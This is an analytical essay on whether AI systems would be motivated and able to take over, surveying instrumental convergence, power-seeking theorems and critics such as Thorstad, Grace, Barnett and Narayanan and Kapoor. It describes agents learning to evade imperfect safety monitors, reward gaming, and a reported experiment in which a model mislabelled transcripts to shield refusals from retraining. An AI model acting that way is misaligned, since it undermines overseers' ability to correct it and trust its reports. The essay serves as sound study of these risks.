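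Amodei grants that the country of AIs could take over, and says the key question is whether it would choose to. He doesn't think anyone can answer that from first principles. He regards misalignment as a real risk with a measurable probability, but doesn't accept that theory alone shows it is even probable. He thinks the AIs' ability makes it urgent to investigate their motives, but isn't evidence of what those motives are.

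Amodei draws the same distinction in discussing human attackers. Causing mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and people who have one may be less likely to have the other. Someone with the training to release a plague probably has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Amodei worries that AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive. The example also suggests why experience with talented humans may be a poor guide to AI itself. The kind of life that made people experts may be part of what keeps them from mass murder, and AI gets its skills in another way.

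Amodei is more cautious than Karnofsky about where to place the burden of proof. He thinks a credible risk justifies significant sacrifices by Anthropic. But laws also require sacrifices from people who doubt the danger, so he would start with rules that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and add stricter rules if stronger evidence appears.

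## The view that a sufficiently able AI would try by default

Karnofsky and Amodei leave open what motives an AI would have. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to develop an older argument that almost any goal would give an AI a motive for takeover, because power would help achieve it.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

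He starts by defining a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. For a robot that can alter its own software, one of the best actions is to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps in every later game. But a careless change might alter its goal and ruin every later game. The robot therefore has reason to study itself, and to state exactly what it is trying to achieve, before it changes anything.

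A self-improving AI also has reason to remove its own inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. Markets and natural selection penalise such mistakes only when a competitor finds them, but Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would look for them in advance and come to behave like the ideal agent of economics, which maximises the expected value of a *utility function*, a numerical scoring of outcomes. This step from a loose collection of habits to the single-minded pursuit of one goal is open to doubt. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by keeping an inconsistency that nobody is around to exploit.

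A chess-playing robot should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. More computing power would improve its play, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that the harmless-looking goal of playing chess well gives the robot a motive to break into computers and rob banks. The robot would do this without malice, because its scoring of outcomes doesn't count its victims' losses. The paper adds that a system does better to acquire resources early, partly so that it can keep others from using them.

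Omohundro still saw hope for safe AI despite the drives. Some unusual goals, such as switching oneself off, don't produce them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning an AI's goals with human values is extremely hard, although simple proposals tend to reproduce the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could therefore be highly intelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that this is possible even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them,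 because an AI could be a superb planner but lack the faculty needed to understand them.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. It implies that great intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, but not how likely a real AI is to have a strange goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he argues only against an implausibly strong rival view, that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, the goals of real systems could cluster loosely around what their developers wanted.

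*Instrumental convergence* is supposed to make an agent's behaviour predictable even when its final goals are unknown. Bostrom names five things that make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. The table applies them to Omohundro's robot and adds some of the exceptions Bostrom allows.

| Instrumental goal | Why the chess robot would have it | When the reason weakens |
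|---|---|---|
| Survival | It plays no chess while it is off | Copies with the same goal would carry on playing |
| Keeping its present goal | With a different goal it would play less chess | A changed goal would win it the trust of partners it needs |
| Better thinking | It would choose better moves | It can get reliable expert advice instead |
| Better technology | It could run faster on the same hardware | Development costs more than the gain is worth |
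| Resources | More computing power means deeper search | Resources are costly to get, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An instrumental goal lasts only as long as it serves the final goal.

Modest final goals are not obviously safer than ambitious ones. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using more resources to check that there really were 32. Each check would make it slightly more certain, so if it could get more resources without any downside and had nothing better to do, it would never have enough of them.

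Together the two theses explain why an AI might have a motive for takeover without malice. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. By instrumental convergence, this system would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and Bostrom observes that humans may be threats and are certainly physical resources. For a time, cooperating with people may be the best way to get more digits. But if the system ever expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal has not changed.

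### Yudkowsky and Soares, step by step

Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this reasoning to AI that developers train instead of programming by hand. Its argument has four steps:

1. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
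2. Those goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
3. Almost any such goals are easier to achieve with humans out of the way.
4. A superintelligence that acted on this would win.

The first three are about motivation and the fourth is about ability.

**Persistence.** In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Another page on the book's site, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, asks whether an AI could cure ageing if it tended to give up at the first setback. MIRI's *The Problem* goes further and treats solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but never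 stops trying to win.

The Stockfish example supports less than MIRI needs. Stockfish pursues a win relentlessly within a game but has no goals beyond it. An AI could pursue each task people give it just as persistently without having goals that outlast the task. Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, thinks that succeeding at long tasks without acquiring more wants would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising. One commenter denied that the ability implies the wants. Another replied that wanting comes in degrees and that language models already want things to some degree. That seems right, but it leaves open how far into the future those wants extend.

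**Unintended goals.** Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but it gave them separate desires for things like food and mates. Once people were clever enough, they invented birth control and calorie-free sweeteners, which let them satisfy those desires without having children or taking in calories. In the same way, an AI might acquire goals that only roughly match what its developers reward, and the difference might not show until the AI can satisfy those goals in new ways.

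Evolution shows that a crude training process can miss its target, but this one case is little evidence of how far AI training will miss. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier stresses that developers train today's most capable systems on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She adds that when these systems have acted against people's interests, the reasons have been familiar, such as flattery that keeps users coming back. MIRI replies that good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence because many of the problems appear only at higher ability, when a mistake may be fatal. Collier thinks this reply depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book barely defends, but Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on one. Gradual progress wouldn't prevent training from producing the wrong goals, but it would give developers more chances to notice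 them in systems too weak to overpower humanity.

The book's site describes the danger as indifference. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with perhaps ten thousand strange preferences, none of which it could satisfy best by leaving today's humans happy and free. Some of these preferences are open-ended, so more resources always help. The AI also has an urgent reason to interfere with people, because they might otherwise build a rival superintelligence.

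Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never adequately explain why strange goals would lead to human extinction, since people keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species as a side effect. That example fairly illustrates indifference, but some monkeys survive because some people care about them, and an AI that cared slightly about humans might leave them something too. The review's objection is stronger against extinction than against takeover, because monkeys in a nature reserve are alive but have no say in what happens to the forest.

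The last step is that the AI would win, and it is the only step that assumes an AI could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, but they expect it to use technology that people didn't know was possible, just as the Aztecs hadn't known guns were possible. If this step is false, the other three imply that AIs would either try to take control and fail, or want control and wait.

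### Reward for high scores

A more recent version of the argument depends less on evolution and more on how companies train AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI, and it can reward only what it detects. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in which a boat-racing program circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that human graders are sometimes mistaken or confused, so they will sometimes reward a system for deceiving them.

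*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives when an imperfect monitor enforces safety rules. As an invented example, suppose an agent finishes 60% of its tasks if it respects the rules and 90% if it breaks them. It gains one point for each finished task and loses two for each detected violation. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points per task, against 0.6 for respecting them. If it catches 20%, breaking the rules earns only 0.5, so respecting them earns more. But training also gives the agent practice at evading the monitor, so the detection rate may fall below 20%.

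Baum argues that under these conditions, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles and ignore what the rules reveal about people's intentions. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to respect the rules in only one.

An AI that came to care about the score itself would have a reason to seize control of whatever produces it, and to stop people from correcting it. Omohundro described part of this problem in his 2008 talk. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize its internal count of wins, it can increase the count without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of real chess games. Developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network they train, so they can't simply use that remedy.

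Still, training an AI to score well might produce something less dangerous, such as a habit of cutting corners or an interest only in the score for the present task. Neither would give the AI much reason to try to take over the world. Researchers have begun to test directly for reward-seeking.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen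 trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

He traces the motive to how AI is scored in training. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he worries that training gives AI an incentive to score well on a task, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, restated the orthogonality thesis, saying that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

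In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year if developers didn't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply a roughly 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to one. This estimate is rough because the 10% figure allows for some slowing, while the one-in-three figure assumes none. Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply about a 10% chance of disempowerment, given that capable AI is possible and people have strong incentives to build it.

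Christiano is far more worried than Carlsmith was, and much of his urgency comes from how soon he expects AI to be able to overpower humanity. But he is less certain of extinction than MIRI's research leaders, who put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response. He thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, but he hopes AI systems will help find a solution as they improve.

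### From useful power to seized power

Instrumental convergence supports the claim that power would be useful to an AI, but the motivation premise requires that some AI will seize it. In his definition, Bostrom infers the second claim from the first with the word "implying". Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges that inference, including the attempts to prove it mathematically.

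In the terms of Carlsmith's employee example, the pi calculator has no inhibition, and if it failed it would lose only the digits it would otherwise have calculated. Suppose it would get one unit of digits by cooperating, a million by controlling the Earth, and none after a failed attempt. With any chance of success above one in a million, it would do better to attempt takeover than to cooperate forever, though it might do better still by waiting for better odds. The argument works for an agent like this because Bostrom has stipulated that it has one unlimited goal, but an AI that comes out of training may be quite different.

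Applying the argument to a real AI requires three further claims. One is that the AI has goals that extend well beyond its current task and that more resources would keep advancing. In *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, AI Impacts accepts that some goals would produce very constrained behaviour, but doubts that people would find systems with such goals valuable enough to build. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks existing systems have only narrow goals of this sort.

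The view also requires that nothing else the AI cares about outweighs the gain from taking over. This is a stronger condition than misalignment, since an AI with many unintended goals might still never attempt a takeover if it were also strongly averse to deceiving or coercing people. Finally, the view requires that, given the odds of success, trying is better for the AI than the best available alternative.

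Yudkowsky and Soares argue well for the claim about far-reaching goals. If even one of an AI's thousands of preferences is open-ended, more resources will always be useful to it. But having thousands of preferences also makes it more likely that some of them concern people, especially in a system that learned from human writing, and this makes the claim about outweighing harder to establish. Baum's analysis is more helpful for that claim. If training repeatedly rewards an agent for breaking rules when nobody is looking, it weakens the inhibitions that might otherwise have stopped the agent from taking power it could use.

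## The view that able AI would still have no reason to take over

Some people grant, at least for the sake of argument, that AI may become able to overpower humanity, but doubt that it would try. They only need to show that the AI people actually build will probably have no goal that calls for a takeover, or will have a better option, even if other possible AIs would be harmful.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

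The psychologist Steven Pinker and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun are the best-known critics who think the fear of AI takeover projects human nature onto machines. They argue that people crave rank and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who competed for them. AI has no such ancestry, so it could be brilliant at physics without wanting to rule. Even among humans, great ability does not always bring ambition, since plenty of brilliant scientists work contentedly for less brilliant managers.

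This means the critics agree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though they conclude from it that we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to be tyrannical, while Bostrom concludes that we can't count on it to be kind.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power as a means to its goals without craving it, like Omohundro's chess robot. This answers the objection that AI would lack our evolved instincts for power. An AI might also acquire such instincts without evolution, since a system that learns from human writing could pick up some human ambition. But the critics are right that an AI wanting power only as a means has no reason to pursue it once doing so would hinder its goals more than help them, whereas a human tyrant might carry on regardless.

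### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines mathematically whether the worry about power-seeking is only anthropomorphism. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world made up of states, each with a reward. The agent's current state and action determine its next state, sometimes with an element of chance. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as any rule could.

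In one of their examples, an agent can switch itself off permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Simplifying slightly, there is one place on the left where it can stay for good and two on the right. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it chooses whichever of the four final states, including being off, has the highest reward. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them.

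| Where the reward of 4 falls | Number of arrangements | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Being off | 6 | Switches itself off |
| The place on the left | 6 | Goes left |
| Either place on the right | 12 | Goes right |

The agent stays on in 18 of the 24 arrangements of the four numbers. It goes right twice as often as left because the right-hand room has twice as many places to end up. The counts would be the same for any four different numbers.

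In the claim that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, "most" refers to the versions of any given reward function produced by shuffling which states get which rewards. If the outcomes of one action include a copy of every outcome of another, and the two sets meet some further conditions about how they connect, then at least as many shuffled versions favour the action with more outcomes as favour the other. Turner and Tadepalli's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens the result for this environment, proving that at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of outcomes and a dead one only one screen, perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

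Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state *s*, with later rewards shrunk by the discount rate γ. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the higher of two such rewards.

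The theorem shows that, within its assumptions, a tendency to keep options open doesn't require a human-like instinct. But those assumptions are strong. The theorem covers optimal policies in a finite world where the agent can see everything, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. The sequel drops many of these assumptions. It covers many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that someone can redirect them by changing a setting such as the goal.

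Two other limits matter more for takeover. Turner and colleagues point out that counting every arrangement of rewards equally ignores that developers choose rewards on purpose. They also only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which surveys these results, treats it as an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss at all. It adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

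### Thorstad's three objections

A tendency to stay switched on is not enough to show that AI would try to take over. In the June 2026 text of *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad calls the further claim needed *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. He raises three objections to deriving this claim from the theorem.

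**The theorem doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity.** It concerns whether an AI would resist being switched off, which would matter a great deal if the AI were already trying to disempower us. Power, in the theorem's sense, is just a good position from which to reach one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

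**The danger would be too easy to fix.** Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does something like counting sheep. With 97 resting places in Dreamland and three in the two rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then choose Dreamland. If that is right, engineers can solve the problem by adding a Dreamland. If it is wrong, presumably because any sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

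A defender of the theorem could say that real options differ in ways that sheep-counting states don't, because controlling a power station lets an agent do things that counting a different sheep does not. That is true, but this defense relies on claims about what agents would value, not on the theorem's count.

**Rearranging an agent's values on paper doesn't change what it does.** Suppose an agent values being off at 3, each state it can move between in the left-hand room at 2, and each of those in the right-hand room at 1. It will switch itself off. If the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, it would go to the right-hand room instead, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad compares himself with someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He could also blackmail or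 murder her. Each extra crime adds many more arrangements of values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

This last objection is the most damaging, because it means that a result about most reward functions doesn't tell us what a trained AI will probably do. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, makes a similar point with an example he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect your car not to start, because carmakers arrange the parts very precisely. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI developers can select motives with similar precision. The objection therefore removes a reason to expect bad motives, but it doesn't show that training produces good ones.

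Thorstad does offer some evidence that it will. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. This seems a fair answer to stories about machines that misunderstand instructions. It is weaker evidence about motives, since an AI that understood morality but didn't care about it would give the same answer.

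### Limited and rule-bound aims

The classic argument is about an AI that takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful systems need to be like that. She describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. If it were given a better algorithm, then control of the windows, then further improvements, it might eventually upgrade your house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising it a *pseudo-agent*. This includes people, because perfect maximising takes too much computation for any physical system.

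Many useful machines might fall well below people on this range. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. It would also have no tendency to become more single-minded, unless some reflex led it to think about its own design.

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find and remove its inconsistencies. Grace agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but is unsure where it leads. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, it might decide to like them equally, but its preferences would still be circular. Grace suspects that such repairs succeed more often than they fail,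 but the agent has to make them using the same judgment that is flawed.

Customers may not want a maximiser either. Grace says employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If maximisers tend to do damage when their goals are slightly off, buyers will see small cases of this damage and choose something milder. She imagines AI that behaves "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". It makes forecasts and strategic plans, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to control everybody's brain, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

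Many useful goals may also be too short-term to justify a takeover. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so Grace sees limited demand for AI that does. Carlsmith agrees that the classic arguments are weak here, since they often assume an AI will care about the whole future of the universe.

Finally, an AI's goals might be close enough to ours. Yudkowsky once argued that leaving a single ingredient, such as boredom, out of an AI's values could ruin the future. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Systems that learn from many examples rarely make that kind of mistake, and the faces they generate nearly always have noses. She allows one serious exception, because if training produced an AI that only pretended to share its trainers' goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

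Later developments have weakened part of Grace's case. In one safe future she describes, most customers want systems like the GPT and DALL-E models of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe developers giving AI agents more and more tools, and permission to make decisions without human input. There is plainly a large market for systems that pursue goals.

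Her points about rule-bound and short-range aims hold up better against this, but people may push AI towards longer horizons themselves. Mjreard, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, notes that anyone who asks for coffee within five minutes would want to know if a far better cup were available one second later, and a business would want to know if it could make much more money in thirteen months than in twelve. The more able an AI is, the shorter its horizon also has to be for safety. An AI that cares only about the next year has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take ten years, but it might have reason to attempt one that would take a week.

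### Whether able AI must want anything

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject much of this, because they think training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it want things. A review in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* singles this out as the step their 2025 book never establishes. The book devotes about 2,500 words to it and four chapters to a fictional account of how a superintelligence might kill everyone.

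The book's example is a self-driving taxi. An AI that memorised the turns from city hall to the airport would be useless in another city, so developers would train it to build its own map and plan a route. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that such an AI must want to reach its destination. The reviewer sees no need to suppose that it wants anything. The taxi finds a way round a closed road because its design produces that output from its inputs, just as a chess program's design produces moves that defend its queen.

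Yudkowsky and Soares can easily answer part of this objection, because the chess program does want to win by their definition of wanting. The reviewer has a stronger point in asking for proof that general skill produces lasting goals that a system would defend against change.

The reviewer has since reposted the piece with a note about contrary evidence, and the figures in the note match an experiment by Lynch and colleagues. They gave AI models transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as one that would have helped with mass surveillance, and asked them to label whether that model had complied. The right label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers also told the models that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong label 74.4%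 of the time. When told instead that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" this way, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time on the same transcripts.

The reviewer concludes that at least these models choose their actions based on the consequences they expect, and calls this a gesture towards a goal. That seems right. The models also considered a consequence outside the task, which was how developers would train later models, so their behaviour is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument than a taxi avoiding a closed road is.

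Still, the result is narrow. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and chose cases that Claude models tend to care about. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label between 1% and 14% of the time. Opus 4.8's accuracy rose to 92.2% under a stricter definition of compliance. In the quoted reasoning, the models were trying to protect ethical refusals, which is very different from seeking power for themselves. But the result does show that a model can acquire a value in training and then act on it against its instructions for the task. The same behaviour would be much more alarming if the value were worse.

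### Earning instead of conquering

Matthew Barnett grants far more than most sceptics. In a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay, he accepted that AI systems may be intelligent, good at coordinating, and intent on goals that humans don't share, but he doubted that violent conquest would be worth it for them. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". War is wasteful by comparison. Everyone whose plans a conquest would spoil, including other AI systems, has a reason to resist it. A plot can also leak or fail, and the plotter might lose everything.

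Barnett thinks both sides in a future war would probably include humans and AI systems, so he doesn't expect a war between AI and humanity. He adds that if different values were enough to make powerful agents attack one another, history would contain far more attempts at world conquest. Almost everyone else on Earth has values at least slightly different from his, and they haven't disempowered him.

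A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* replied that Barnett was only denying that takeover would be easy. Barnett answered that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because an AI could calculate that conquest would leave it one paperclip worse off and decide against it. He is right that a takeover could be easy without being worthwhile. But his argument depends on the AI losing a lot through conquest, and the easier the takeover, the less it would probably lose. If trade would bring an AI half of what it could get by force, force would leave it better off unless it lost more than the other half in the takeover.

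Barnett's evidence from human history comes mostly from people of roughly equal ability. In the same discussion, Erich Grunewald raised the Neanderthals as a harder case for Barnett's view. Violence against them was costly for early humans too, peaceful trade was presumably possible, and humans often fought one another instead of forming a single side. The Neanderthals still died out, in Grunewald's view largely because of human activity. Barnett agreed that AI is risky, but replied that the example shows only that a more intelligent population sometimes displaces another, while he was disputing the claim that it does so by default.

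A more immediate difficulty is that the peaceful alternative may not exist. Grace expects that AI systems probably won't be paid and that their owners will keep the proceeds of their work. An AI in that position can't save money to buy what it wants. Another commenter on LessWrong doubted that an AI would put much value on anything people offered it, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people would struggle to commit to sharing the future with it. Barnett's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to create a fair bargain for AI systems than as a forecast of what they would do without one.

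Even if AI systems gained power lawfully, the result might be bad for humans. Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined AI systems that legally acquire most of the world's wealth, decide that humans use too many resources, and legally reduce people's rights and numbers until a small population remains in something like a nature reserve. Barnett is much less worried by peaceful takeovers. He argues that if robots were just like people except for what they are made of, we should let them get rich, as we let one another. Cotton-Barratt accepted that, but thought people who create such powerful beings have a special responsibility for how they turn out.

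### What would count against this view

Pinker and LeCun's view would be harder to defend if AI systems with harmless tasks and no history of competing with rivals regularly resisted being switched off, or collected computing power they didn't need. The evidence against it would be stronger if more capable systems did these things more often. *The Veto Variable* reports that researchers have measured power-seeking in trained agents, but only in very simple grid-based environments.

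Developers could test Thorstad's objection about shuffled goals by training the same system many times with small changes in the data or setup. If the copies ended up with very different goals, many of which favoured escaping human control, the shuffled versions would be realistic possibilities. Thorstad would be right to ignore them if the copies all ended up with much the same values.

Grace describes what we should expect to see if her doubts are correct, so it is fairly clear what would refute them. If she is right, training would never unexpectedly produce an agent, and nobody would see an inconsistent system make itself more consistent. It would also count against her if systems trained only on short tasks began saving resources for later ones. The strongest evidence against Barnett's view would be an AI that could earn and keep real wealth but stole it anyway, or that honoured agreements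 only until it was strong enough to break them.

Evidence against this view would be harder to find in the systems that matter most because, as Thorstad acknowledges, an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would have little reason to reveal its plan.

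## The view that AI will not be able to overpower humanity

People who expect any AI takeover attempt to fail have much less need to know an AI's motives, although a hostile system might still do serious damage.

People who hold this view believe either that AI skill will level off before it becomes dangerous or that even very high skill won't turn into power over the world. The second belief has held up much better, though it is less popular. *Why They Disagree* counts ten speakers who see no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but only two who argue that physical and infrastructural constraints would prevent a fast takeover.

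### The claim that AI skill will level off

In 2025, it looked plausible that AI progress was levelling off. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) found that large language models "show no signs of the exponential improvements characteristic of 2022 and 2023". Its main example was OpenAI's GPT-5 project, which ran into so much trouble that the company released the result as GPT-4.5. That model was a modest improvement and made up answers about 37% of the time.

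The conclusion that AI progress had plateaued was wrong, though it was a fair reading of a disappointing few months. AI improved so fast in 2026 that nobody can now argue that we are safe because progress has already stalled. Even prominent sceptics who doubt that AI will affect the world quickly agree that it is improving quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that capabilities were advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect quick improvement to continue. Progress could still stall at some higher level, but that is a guess, and a stall would offer little comfort if AI at that level were already dangerous.

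A narrower reason for doubt is that AI still struggles with open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on tasks where success is easy to verify, where it has improved rapidly. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the best agents produced. Taking over the world would be an extremely open-ended task, so this weakness matters for now, but nothing in the result suggests that AI will stay behind.

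### Skill at tasks and power over the world

The best case for this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so the progress of 2026 doesn't refute their view. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough.

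They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. On this account, it is a mistake to rank mice, humans and AI by intelligence and assume that the most intelligent will rule the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feared chain of events in which AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and its power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power, and they think it is easier to make AI unable to overpower humanity than to ensure that it wouldn't try.

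Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan's slides on the essay describe three kinds of limit on human performance. Chess players are limited by computation, which is why machines are far better at chess. Medical researchers are limited by missing knowledge, and writing has intrinsic limits that extra computation does little to change. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess. On this basis, he and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

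The persuasion prediction matters more for takeover than the forecasting prediction, because an AI without a body would need human help. The existing evidence on persuasion is limited. In one set of tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the people being persuaded stood to lose either nothing or a £20 bonus that would go to charity, so the stakes were far lower than in helping an AI against their own side. If the forecasting prediction failed, it would damage Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human limits, but predicting an election result doesn't give an AI control over who wins.

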